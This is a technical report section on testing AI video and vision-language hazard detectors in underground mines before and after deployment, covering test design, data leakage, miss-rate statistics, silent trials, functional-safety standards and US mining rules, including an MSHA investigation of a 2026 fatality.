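Engineers using conformal prediction may be able to handle such shifts by detecting them and recalibrating. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a method that adapts to each new mixture of image sources. It met its 95% target in most of 100 test environments, while the standard method failed in many. This could help in a new tunnel that combines familiar amounts of dust, darkness and glare. It offers much less assurance for a first fire, because those images come from a source missing from the calibration data.

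Recalibration without labels has a similar limit. In Sharma and Dutta's study, one such method brought average coverage on sketches back to 89–90%, but coverage for the worst category stayed at zero. Calibrating each category on labelled sketches raised the worst category's coverage to about 75%. A mine could label several hundred ordinary frames from a new tunnel within days, but it would still have no frames of a fire there.

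Shift detection compares new frames with the calibration frames and outputs "cannot judge" when they differ too much. It should catch a new tunnel or a failed lamp more easily than a small fire. A flame measuring 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.04% of a 1,280 by 720 frame, so it may barely affect a comparison of whole frames. New overalls or a repainted wall could cause a larger difference even if the model's answers remain correct.

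## Testing a model before deployment

Before anyone relies on a model's alerts, the mine has to measure how often the model misses a person or a fire at that site, because the model's stated confidence does not show this. The mine can borrow much of the method from security video, for which the UK government ran a formal test scheme, and from hospitals, which often run a new model silently before they use its output.

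### Stating the claim

A testable claim names the hazard, the cameras, the distance, the conditions and the response time. "Detects people near vehicles" is too vague to test. A supplier might instead claim that the camera on a loader detects anyone 15 metres ahead, whether standing, crouching or lying down, and warns the driver within 2 seconds, provided that visibility is at least 20 metres and the headlamps work.

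The required distance depends on how far the loader travels before it stops. Suppose the loader moves at 10 kilometres per hour (2.8 metres per second), the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and braking takes 5 metres. With a 2-second warning delay, the loader travels almost 10 metres before it brakes and about 15 metres in total. With a 5-second delay, it would need 23 metres, which is more than the claimed visibility, so a slow model can fail even if it eventually detects everyone.

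The claim should also state what the system does outside its limits. If visibility drops below 20 metres, the system should report "cannot judge", and the mine operator can test whether it does.

### Collecting footage from the site

The test footage should come from the cameras that the system will use, with the same compression, frame rate and image size. Most of it should show ordinary work, because that is when nearly all false alarms will occur. The mine also needs footage of:

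- empty roadways, with the lamps on and off
- cap lamps and headlamps pointing at the camera
- water sprays running, with and without dust
- shift changes, maintenance and newly parked machines
- lenses at several stages between clean and too dirty to use.

Several of the mine datasets described earlier left out empty scenes or frames too dark to label. A site test should include both, since the live system will receive them.

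i-LIDS, the UK scheme for security video, shows how to organise such a collection. In *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), the Home Office describes datasets of about 24 hours each for most of its alarm scenarios, recorded at different times of day and with different weather and background activity. People acted out alarm events in some sequences, while others contain only ordinary activity. The scheme itself is of little direct use to a mine, because its scenarios include abandoned bags and illegally parked vehicles. The guide's web page, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) User Guide* (2011), also states that the Home Office withdrew the guide and stopped distributing the footage in November 2014. But its rules for testing and scoring still apply to any system that raises alarms from video.

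*CleanCam* is a useful example from fish farming of how to test for dirty lenses. It contains 18,972 real images from underwater cameras with varying amounts of growth on the viewport. Its main test uses only real images and keeps the synthetic ones separate. The 2,157 test images come from just six recording sessions, so they vary much less than 2,157 unrelated images would. To collect similar images, a mine could leave selected lenses uncleaned for several weeks or place a dusty transparent cover in front of a clean lens. The cover is quicker, but it may not reproduce streaks, condensation or mud.

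### Staging rare events

Few mines have footage of a fire or an injured miner on the cameras they want to test, so they have to stage such events or simulate them. Each substitute leaves something out:

| Substitute | What it can test | What it fails to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Theatrical smoke | Response to a growing pale cloud, and whether the alarm reaches the control room | Dark soot, carbon monoxide, and the heat that makes smoke rise and spread along the roof |
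| Dummy | Detection of a motionless body in places too dangerous for a volunteer | Movement, natural posture and body heat |
| Miner acting a role | Real clothing and movement, including positions partly hidden by a parked machine | Injury, panic and close contact with moving machinery |
| Synthetic dust | Many plume densities with exactly known outlines | Dust moving through lamp beams and mixing with spray |
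| Pictures from films or the internet | A wide range of accidents | The mine's own cameras, lamps and roadways |

Huang and colleagues found that DustVeil's overlap with the true outline of the dust was 0.603 on artificial plumes and 0.366 on real ones. The threshold had been chosen on artificial plumes, but this explains little of the gap, because the best threshold for the real images would have raised the overlap only to 0.378. Artificial plumes were therefore good enough for choosing a threshold, but testing on them greatly overstated the accuracy. The same may be true of staged smoke, so a mine should report results from staged and real events separately.

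The mine should also stage harmless scenes. If a crew with a smoke machine appears in every smoke clip and nowhere else, a model can get the right answer by recognising the crew. Testing it on clips of the same crew with the machine off reveals this. Varying the people, positions and lamps between events also helps, because 20 recordings of one dummy in one spot provide little more information than one.

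Burning material underground to produce realistic smoke may be too dangerous, especially in a coal mine. A fire-test gallery on the surface is a better place to do it if the team brings the same camera and lamps, although the air flow and tunnel size will still differ from those in the mine.

### Establishing what happened

Testers need a model-independent record of each event. Tags can show when a miner entered a zone, machine logs can show when a conveyor was running, and valve readings can show when the sprays were on. A carbon monoxide sensor can confirm a fire, but the gas takes time to reach the sensor, so the start time should come from the video or the person who lit the fire.

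All the clocks used in the test have to agree. If the camera's clock is 4 seconds off, a 3-second detection delay can look like 7 seconds, or the alarm can appear to come before the event. A simple way to check is to film a lamp while the sensor system logs when it switches on and off.

At least two people should label what the pictures show, working independently and without seeing the model's output. For DustVeil, the two annotators agreed well on whether a frame contained dust, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But a third person had to settle a disagreement about the label or the outline in 14 of the 72 frames. If trained people disagree this often, the mine should give little weight to a difference of a few points between two models.

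The record should state separately whether the hazard was present and whether anyone could see it in the picture. If a tag shows that a miner was in view of the camera, but no annotator can find the miner in the dark frame, the correct output is "cannot judge". With labels based only on the picture, the frame would be marked as empty and the model would be scored as correct for answering "no hazard found".

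### Keeping test footage separate

Splitting neighbouring frames at random puts near-copies of training images in the test set, so a model can score well by remembering them. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of pictures of data-centre hardware, measures the problem directly. It gives each image a 64-bit code that changes little when the image changes little, and groups images whose codes differ from the group's central image by at most 6 bits. Then:

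leakage rate = test images with a group member in the training set / all test images

With a random split, the leakage rate was 0.75. Keeping each group together cut it to 0. A mine can ask a supplier for the leakage rate. However, most frames from a fixed camera share the same background, so the codes may put all of that camera's frames in a single group. In that case, grouping by event and date is more practical.

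Random splits remain common. *Cross-Scene Weakly Supervised Aircraft-Door Detection and Contour Extraction with Limited Pixel-Level Annotations* audited aircraft-door images and found that 118 of 171 recording sequences had images on both sides of the original split. The problem may affect mining results too. *Spectral-DETR* reached an average precision of 0.973 on a random split of the drilling dataset that Essien and Frimpong used. Essien and Frimpong's best detector reached 0.914 with related images kept on the same side of the split. The two studies used different models and detected different sets of objects, so leakage may account for only part of the difference.

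Putting earlier footage in the training set and later footage in the test set does not fully prevent inflated scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a model that separates surface colour from lighting. The model scored 17.65 decibels when frames were split randomly, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 when they came from different scenes. Most of the inflation remained in the time-based split because the characters, materials and lighting stayed the same throughout each scene, and footage from a fixed mine camera has the same problem.

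A study of a university car park in Peru shows how much this can matter for fixed cameras. Yunganina Mamani, Ccori Coarite and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Learning Object Detectors for Real-Time Parking Occupancy Detection*, trained detectors to tell free spaces from occupied ones by day and night. They then changed only how they divided the images:

| What differed between training and test images | mAP of YOLOv8s at IoU 0.50 to 0.95 |
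|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 0.991 |
| Dates | 0.983 |
| Camera view | 0.974 |
| Dates and camera view | 0.883 |

The two views were similar, with the parking spaces shifted by a median of 13.8 pixels in a picture 640 pixels wide. Changing only the dates or only the view lowered the score by less than 0.02, but changing both lowered it by 0.108. A slightly smaller training set may explain a little of this. For occupied spaces alone, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.72.

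The stricter split also nearly reversed the ranking of the five detectors. Faster R-CNN came last with the random split and first with the strictest one. A buyer who relied on the random split would have rejected the most accurate detector.

How to split footage between training and testing depends on what the test is meant to show. If the mine will fine-tune a model for one fixed camera, the test should use later events from that camera. If it will install the model on more cameras without retraining, the test must use cameras that supplied no training footage. To support a claim about other mines, the test must use footage from a mine that supplied none for training. DustVeil's test supports only claims about the cameras it used, because all six supplied both calibration and test footage.

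The same rule applies to a general VLM used without fine-tuning. Its users still choose a prompt, a confidence threshold and perhaps some worked examples, and they should do so using only development footage. i-LIDS gave developers two public datasets and kept a third private for the final evaluation. A mine should likewise withhold its final test footage from the supplier. Before testing a hosted model, it should make sure the supplier will not train on the uploaded footage.

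### Counting events, delays and the worst conditions

Frame-level scores give long events too much weight. Suppose a test contains one 600-second smoke event and nine 20-second ones, sampled at one frame per second. A model that detects the long event throughout and misses the other nine finds 600 of the 780 smoke frames, a recall of 77%, but only one of the ten events.

Pooling frames from many cameras can also make a model's score misleading. Video anomaly tests often use AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The two frames usually come from different videos. If 100 videos each have ten abnormal and ten normal frames, only 1% of the possible pairs come from the same video. *Look Inside Each Video* (2026) reports shares between 0.071% and 0.388% in four widely used benchmarks. A model can score high by recognising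 which videos tend to contain something abnormal, without identifying when it happens. In a mine, this could happen if most of the smoke footage came from one camera. Calculating AUROC separately for each camera prevents this.

The i-LIDS rules are a good starting point for counting events. A system has ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Further alarms in that window make no difference, and any alarm after it counts as false. If two events happen together, the system has to raise two alarms. Testers count at most one false alarm every five seconds.

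A mine would have to adjust the time limit for each hazard. In ten seconds, the loader from the earlier example travels 28 metres, so a warning that i-LIDS would count as a success could come too late. For early smoke, a minute may be acceptable. The mine should report the share of all events that the system detected in time, along with the median and longest delay. A median calculated only from detected events can make a model look fast because it leaves out the difficult, slow-to-detect events that the model missed.

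The mine should also break down the results by hazard, camera, distance and condition, including combinations such as dust at night with a vehicle's lamps on. The worst result may be due to chance, because results from small groups vary widely. Suppose ten cameras each record 20 events and the model's true recall is 95% on every camera. There is a 54% chance that at least one camera will show a recall of 85% or lower. The mine should test the worst camera again on new events. If recall is still low, the problem is probably real, and the mine should exclude that camera from the claim or improve its lighting.

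### How many events are enough

Suppose a model misses each event with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This "rule of three" gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 30 events therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 events, and more if the model misses any:

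| Missed events | Events needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A good model can easily fail the smallest of these tests. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 events without a miss. The mine should therefore plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many misses to allow.

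Rejecting a poor model takes far fewer events than approving a good one. A detector that misses 13% of people, about the same rate as the fine-tuned detectors in Essien and Frimpong's benchmark, has a 6% chance of finding everyone in 20 independent events. A mine can start with a small test and stage several hundred events only for models that pass it.

Extra frames from the same event add little information. If each event supplies m frames, and the correlation between the model's errors on frames from the same event is ρ, the effective number of independent frames is

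effective number = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A test set of 3,000 frames, ten from each of 300 events, with a within-event correlation of 0.8, has an effective sample size of 3,000 / 8.2, or about 366. Taking ten frames of each event instead of one adds the equivalent of only about 66 independent frames.

The difference can be much larger in public datasets. *Enhancing Object Detection in Underground Mines* uses 30,704 images of mine workers from 58 scenes, an average of 529 per scene. With the same correlation, and assuming scenes of equal size, those images carry about as much information as 72 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, but mine operators should still check how many events, days and cameras a test covers before considering the number of images.

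The rule of three also works for false alarms. If a camera raises none in T days, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/T per day with 95% confidence, provided false alarms occur independently. To show that a camera raises fewer than one false alarm a week, the mine needs three weeks without any.

### Why precision collapses when hazards are rare

Wu and colleagues measured a recall of 89.6% and a false-alarm rate of 15.0% for MonitorVLM on their test set. Most of the test samples showed a violation, but few samples of ordinary footage would.

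Take 10,000 samples, of which 100 contain a violation. The system would produce

- 100 × 0.896, or about 90 true alerts
- 9,900 × 0.150, or about 1,486 false alerts.

The precision is 90 / (90 + 1,486), or about 6%, so an operator would have to check roughly 17 false alerts for every true one. If the system checked every three-second window, 10,000 samples would cover a little over eight hours from a single camera, with about three false alerts a minute.

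For any base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Share of samples with a violation | Precision |
|---|---|
| 69% (the test set) | 93% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in ordinary footage, which may be wrong. If the test samples without a violation were unusually confusing, the real false-alarm rate would be lower. The calculation also counts every sample as a separate alert, although software can merge consecutive alerts. Because Wu and colleagues count a violation reported under the wrong rule as a miss, slightly more than 90 of the alerts could point to a real violation.

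These corrections could considerably reduce the number of false alerts, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% before half of the alerts were correct. The 1% base rate may also be too high, since the MonitorVLM-v2 trial produced fewer than one confirmed violation a day. A mine should therefore ask suppliers for the number of false alarms per camera per day on ordinary footage, because that number is hard to predict from precision on a test set full of hazards.

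### Setting pass marks in advance

The mine should write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people may be tempted to excuse a miss as unfair or accept a slow warning as fast enough. For each hazard, the marks should cover the miss rate, the warning delay, false alarms per day and the share of time in which the system reports "cannot judge". The people who will respond to the alerts should help choose the marks, since they know how many false alarms they can check in a shift.

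A limit on the miss rate should apply to the upper confidence bound instead of the measured rate. If a model misses 2 of 300 events, the measured rate is 0.7% but the upper bound is about 2.1%, so the test has not shown that the true miss rate is below 1%.

i-LIDS combined recall r and precision p in one score, using a "recall bias" α:

F = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

A higher α gives recall more weight. Suppose system A has 90% recall and 50% precision, and system B has 50% recall and 90% precision. With α = 1, both score 0.64. With α = 5, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.54. The Home Office used a higher α for systems that only trigger a recording, because false alarms matter less when nobody has to respond to them immediately.

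Separate pass marks are safer for a mine, because a system can do well on this score, as it can on F1, and still miss people. The Home Office also kept its pass marks secret, so a buyer could not tell what miss rate an approved system might have. A mine should share its pass marks with its workers and with whoever reviews the test.

If a model fails, its developers will probably study the errors and improve it. The test footage then becomes development footage, so the next test needs footage of new events.

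### Comparing the model with what the mine already has

A recall of 90% is hard to judge on its own. For comparison, the mine should run its existing sensors and an ordinary detector on the same events, and ask staff to watch the same cameras without the model's help.

The most useful result is how many events the model finds that the existing system misses. Suppose the existing system misses 30 of 300 events. Model A finds 282 events, including 14 of those 30, and Model B finds only 240, including 25 of the 30. Used with the existing system, A raises the total found from 270 to 284, and B raises it to 295. B is the better addition despite its much lower recall, unless it raises far more false alarms.

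A comparison with older methods is fair only if those methods are set up properly. In an earlier version of the DustVeil comparison, the software rescaled each image's scores separately, so even a clean image seemed to contain dust. EfficientAD falsely flagged 78.0% of the area of dust-free frames with this scaling, but 13.9% with a fixed scale for each camera. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have greatly overestimated DustVeil's advantage.

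Comparisons with staff can mislead in a similar way. People who know they are taking a test pay more attention than they would near the end of a night shift. It is better to stage events during a normal shift without telling the operators when they will happen. Managers, rescuers and anyone who might respond dangerously have to know the timing.

For a VLM, the test should also vary the prompt. The mine can write several reasonable versions of each question before the test and run all of them. If recall changes a lot with the wording, a small edit later could make the system unsafe. If the model's answers to the same prompt vary, the mine should also run each prompt several times. The grounding and calibration tests described earlier fit well at this stage.

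Choosing a prompt by its test-set score inflates that score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true recall of 80%, and the mine tries each on 100 events. If their errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 87% by luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same events, which makes the effect smaller, but the mine should still choose the prompt on development footage.

### Running the system silently

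A silent trial runs the system on live footage but hides its alerts from the people who would act on them. It covers what recorded tests tend to leave out, such as network failures, newly arrived machines and the real mix of conditions. Medical researchers have written the most about the method. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists uses for it, including measuring local performance, choosing thresholds and checking whether the system fits into people's work.

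In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they trained to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on randomly chosen images from the original collection. They then ran a silent trial, using the model on new patients for several months without showing the results to the doctors who treated them. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

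The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. The team had first suspected differences between the patients, such as the new patients being younger, but adjusting for these hardly helped. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent test on another 202 patients, where it scored about 0.91. A mine could have the same problem if a supplier trains a model on exported video clips and then connects it to a live stream with different compression.

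The trial also shows why a single score is not enough. Kwong and colleagues and their clinical experts aimed for a sensitivity (recall) of 90%, because missing a child who needed surgery would be especially harmful. In the first silent run, the model reached 100% by flagging every child.

There is no standard way to run such a trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found that silent trials in health care vary greatly and lack clear guidelines. A mine will therefore have to write its own plan, including how long the trial will last, who may see the outputs, and how people will check them.

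Silent trials measure false alarms, delays and breakdowns well, but they reveal little about misses when hazards are rare. In the MonitorVLM-v2 trial, the system and the inspectors found 96 different violations in four months. At that rate, finding 300 would take more than a year, and there might not be a single fire in that time. Staged events during the trial can provide some of the missing cases.

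The mine also has to find events that the system missed. Watching all the footage is impractical, but an independent source can supply a sample of events. In the MonitorVLM-v2 trial, the inspectors found 32 violations, and the system had found 25 of them, which suggests a recall of 78% (95% confidence interval roughly 61% to 89%). This estimate is probably too high if the system and the inspectors tend to miss the same things, such as people in dark corners.

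The existing alarms and inspections have to continue throughout the trial. The plan should also require reviewers who later discover a danger that still exists, such as a missing conveyor guard, to report it at once, even though this slightly disturbs the trial.

In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a hospital team used the results of a silent run to choose an X-ray system's settings and prepare its safety case, the formal argument that the system is safe. A mine can use its own trial in the same way, as long as it keeps the failures in the record.

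### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to the whole system that produced it, so the mine should record the model version, prompt, threshold, image size, frame rate, compression and camera settings, and retest when any of them changes. New lamps, machines, overalls or ventilation can matter as much as new software. Several minor changes can also add up to a serious one. In the car-park study, a small shift in the camera's view and a change of dates together reduced accuracy far more than either did alone.

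A supplier may update a hosted model without changing the product's name, so the mine should insist on a fixed version and advance notice of updates. A newer model may score better on average and still miss events that the old one found.

After a small change, the mine can rerun the stored test events and look at every event whose result changed. For example, if the old version found 290 of 300 events, and the new one finds ten that the old one missed but misses eight that the old one found, the total rises to 292 despite eight new failures. The mine should examine these failures before it accepts the update, especially if they all involve one camera or hazard.

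The stored events become less useful as developers tune the system to them, so each retest should include some new ones. Changing the camera position or moving to another tunnel requires a larger set of new events and another silent trial, because the old footage no longer represents what the system will receive.

Performance can also decline without any deliberate change. For DustVeil, Huang and colleagues built reference images from the earlier and later halves of the calibration recordings, with a median gap of 14 days. Overlap was slightly lower with these than with the reference image from the whole period, by 0.015 and 0.007. These losses are small, but two weeks is a short time in a mine, and a regular check can catch larger ones. Once a week, a miner could walk a marked route in front of each camera, in a safe place and with the machines stopped, while control room staff confirm that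 the system detects the miner at every mark. If the system misses the miner at any mark, the camera should be treated as faulty until someone finds the cause.

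## Advisory tool or safety function: what standards and mining law require

A mine can't judge whether a test result is good enough until it has decided how it will use the model's output. An engineer could use a VLM to find old footage of a conveyor fault, but the same model could also be used to stop a loader when a miner is in front of it. Missing one event in ten would be a nuisance in the footage search but could kill someone if the loader depends on the model to stop.

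### Four roles

| Role | What follows from an output | What a miss costs | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching past footage | A person watches the clips | Someone overlooks a clip or searches for longer | A spot check on the mine's own recordings |
| Prompting a human check | A person looks at the live picture or visits the place | Little, if existing inspections continue | A site test and a silent trial, with false alerts counted per day |
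| Raising an alarm | People stop work or leave | People who trust the alarm stay in danger | Also an upper bound on the miss rate and delay for each hazard, and a fault signal when the camera cannot see |
| Stopping a machine or cutting power | Equipment acts without a human decision | The machine keeps moving towards someone | Also development and assessment under a functional-safety standard |

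The biggest change comes with the alarm, because people start to treat its silence as a sign of safety.

An advisory tool can become a safety function without any change to the software. At the Lilou mine, the video system that checks drilling has cut manual checking by 80%, according to 大众日报. If nobody else looks at those holes now, the system has become the main check, even if its documentation describes it as an aid. A mine should therefore judge the system's role by what people and machines do with its output, and reconsider that role whenever a manual inspection is discontinued.

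Stopping a conveyor is usually harmless, but stopping a ventilation fan lets methane build up. The mine therefore has to define each machine's safe state before it lets any software trigger a stop.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that protect people. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as a basic standard for all kinds of industry that covers hardware and software and treats failure probabilistically. The standard defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state for a specific hazardous event (definition reprinted in ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024). Stopping a machine before it touches a miner fits this definition, but watching the roadway for danger does not, because it specifies neither an event nor a safe state.

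The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. It uses one measure for functions needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously. The last column below applies the rule of three to the limit in the second column.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Events without a miss needed to show the weakest value in the second column |
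|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 30,000 |

The SIL figures apply to the whole chain from sensor to brake. Suppose the sensor fails on 0.5% of occasions, the software on 2% and the brake on 0.3%. The chain then fails on about 2.8%, which is in the SIL 1 band, although the sensor and the brake alone would each qualify for SIL 2.

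The protection system on a machine that works near people has to act many times a shift, so the hourly measure applies. If a loader meets a miner on foot five times an hour, the system can miss at most one encounter in 500,000 to stay below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the weakest limit in the table. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1.5 million encounters without a miss. The fine-tuned detectors in Essien and Frimpong's benchmark missed about 13% of miners in single images. At five encounters an hour, a system that missed 13% of encounters would fail about once every hour and a half.

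This comparison is rough because video gives a detector several chances per encounter, and because the SIL bands formally cover random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out relay. A model that overlooks a miner in glare has a systematic failure, which ISO/IEC define as one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, procedures or similar factors. Engineers can guard against a burnt-out relay by installing a second one, but a second copy of the same model would probably overlook the same miner.

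### Why a large learned model is hard to certify

IEC 61508 controls systematic failures in software mainly through requirements on how engineers develop it. They must specify what the software should do, design it to match, and check each step, with stricter requirements at higher safety integrity levels. A VLM has no such specification of what counts as a person. Its behaviour comes from training data, so an assessor cannot trace a failure to detect a miner to a faulty line of code or a broken requirement.

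*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of TR 5469, warns that it is hard to explain why machine-learned functions behave as they do or to guarantee their performance. It also warns that a model is wrong about important cases missing from its training data, that further training on common cases can make it worse at rare but real ones, and that a model that keeps learning in use moves away from the version the engineers tested. Freezing the model solves only the last of these problems.

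ISO/IEC note that mature functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some forbid it. Their report TR 5469 helps engineers reason about the risks and classifies uses of AI partly by their effect on the safety system. The final draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), assigns level A1 to AI inside a safety system that can make automated decisions, and A2 to AI inside one that cannot, such as a diagnostic aid. Lower levels include AI outside the safety function, with or without an indirect effect on it. A VLM that stops a loader would be at A1, while one that only searches old footage would be near the lowest level.

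TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot obtain certification against it. ISO/IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will cover AI within a safety function, AI tools for developing one, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A mine that hears of a VLM "certified for functional safety" should ask which standard, safety function and integrity level the certificate covers.

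### Giving the safety function to a simpler system

The usual reply is that the VLM doesn't need to be certified if it only advises and a simpler system performs the safety function. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a version of this for cars. Car makers grade safety functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. The proposal pairs a complex AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a verified safe state and a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B.

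In a mine, a magnetic proximity system could stop the machine while a VLM points out people farther away. If the VLM missed someone, the miner would still have the proximity system's protection, as long as the VLM could not delay, silence or override the stop. The system that stops the machine also needs its own sensor. A monitor that only checked the VLM's stated confidence would not intervene if the VLM was confident that an occupied roadway was empty.

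Letting the VLM trigger additional stops can create new risks, because frequent false stops give people a reason to bypass the equipment and a sudden stop can cause an accident. For some dangers, the mine has no simpler system to fall back on. For example, magnetic proximity detection cannot detect a visitor without a tag. The VLM's advice may still be useful in such cases, but the mine cannot count it as certified protection.

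A system that uses a hosted model also depends on the network. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a certified fallback controller has to satisfy standards such as IEC 61508, which were not written for cloud-based control loops. A mine should therefore keep any stop function on local equipment that works when the connection fails.

### US rules on methane and smoke

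US methane rules for underground coal mines describe a mature safety function. The limits below for working places and the airways that supply them come from eCFR's *Actions for excessive methane*. The limits for monitors on coal-cutting and loading machines come from eCFR's *Mandatory Safety Standards—Underground Coal Mines*.

| Condition | Required response |
|---|---|
| 1.0% methane in the working place | Switch off machinery in the affected area, correct the ventilation at once and stop other work |
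| 1.5% methane in the working place | Withdraw everyone except those the law exempts, and disconnect electrical equipment at the power source |
| 1.0% methane at a machine's monitor | The monitor gives a warning |
| 2.0% methane at a machine's monitor | The monitor shuts the machine down |
| Faulty monitor | The monitor shuts the machine down |

The last row is the hardest for a VLM to match. The methane monitor treats its own failure as a danger, while a VLM whose camera has a dirty lens may report no hazards. Mines must also calibrate each monitor with a known mixture of methane and air at least every 31 days, but no single reference picture could check a VLM in the same way.

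The 1.0% rule exempts only intrinsically safe atmospheric monitoring systems from the order to switch off electrical equipment in the affected area. An ordinary electric camera there would have to be switched off, so the VLM would receive no images from it just when gas was present.

For fire, one permitted arrangement for enclosed transformer stations and similar installations uses sensors for heat and for carbon monoxide or smoke. The sensors must cut the power, sound an alarm and close the doors at 74 °C (165 °F), at 10 parts per million of carbon monoxide above the normal level, or at a smoke density of 0.022 per metre. Converted with the haze formula, that smoke density gives

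β = 0.022 × ln(10) = 0.051 per metre

visibility = 3.912 / β = about 77 metres

This smoke would remove only about 22% of the contrast across a 5-metre-long enclosure. Fauzan and Surya's models lost little accuracy at naming objects in fog of similar density, but that does not show they would report such thin smoke.

Some compressors may run without such sensors if a designated person can see them at all times and can cut the power and start fire suppression. The rule requires a person, so a VLM could not fill that role. It is less clear whether a person watching through a camera would qualify.

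### US rules on proximity detection

Continuous mining machines cut coal with a rotating drum and move through narrow roadways, often under remote control. They had killed 35 miners in US underground coal mines since 1984 by pinning, crushing or striking them, according to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) in its *Final Rule on Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines* (2015). MSHA expected the rule to prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries in ten years.

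The last transition period ended in March 2018. The rule now covers all continuous mining machines except full-face ones, but not shuttle cars or loaders. When a machine is moving between places or repositioning, the system must warn a miner and then stop the machine before it touches them. If a machine-mounted part of the system fails, the machine may move only to leave an unsafe place for repair, with a warning signal on. The mine must check the system every shift and keep the records for at least a year.

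The eCFR definition of a proximity detection system includes components that miners wear, so a camera-only system does not appear to satisfy the rule, however accurate its model is.

These requirements were in the federal text dated 20 July 2026. MSHA removed several other rules a week later. J. J. Keller's *MSHA finalizes several deregulatory actions* (2026) lists them as the rules on conveyor-belt approval, blacksmith shops, diesel emission limits and flame safety lamps. Their removal does not affect the methane limits or the proximity rule.

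### The death at Deer Run Mine

On 5 March 2026, Jessie Smith, a 32-year-old continuous mining machine operator, was moving his machine by remote control at the Deer Run coal mine in Illinois when its conveyor tail swung and pinned him against the coal wall, killing him. MSHA's *March 5, 2026 Fatality* (2026) gives the results of the official investigation.

The machine had a magnetic proximity system with two zones. The system gave a warning when a miner's wearable device entered the outer zone, and disabled both the drive and the swing of the tail when the device entered the inner (shutdown) zone.

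Smith's device was not on his body. A colleague found it inside the conveyor tail, where the surrounding metal shielded it from the fields. The system therefore calculated that the device was outside the shutdown zone and let the machine move. Investigators recreated the situation with the device in a pouch on a miner's belt, and the system stopped the machine before contact every time. They concluded that the system would have protected Smith if he had worn the device as the manual recommends.

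Other operators at the mine did the same. A foreman had seen Smith take the device out of the tail a week earlier and had spoken to him about it. The foreman had also caught another operator doing this about two months before the accident. The mine had no written policy for disciplining these operators. MSHA found that the mine had failed to ensure that operators wore the devices correctly and that people stayed out of the danger zone around moving machines.

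The stop function passed its tests, but it depended on how the operator wore the device, which the machine could not check. Under IEC 61508, engineers should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and hiding a device that keeps halting the work is an example. After the accident, the mine required operators to wear the device visibly at about chest height and a foreman to check it at the start and middle of each shift. The investigation provides no evidence on whether a camera system would have made a difference.

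### Approval for explosive atmospheres

A camera near a coal face also needs approval as electrical equipment, whatever software analyzes its images. Under US law, equipment is "permissible" when it meets federal specifications meant to ensure that it will not cause a mine explosion or fire. MSHA applies this requirement to proximity systems too.

Equipment is not exempt from permissibility rules just because it protects workers. A mine that wanted to use battery-powered respirators near the face had to petition for a change to the rule because no such respirator met the permissibility standard. GovInfo published the petition in 2026.

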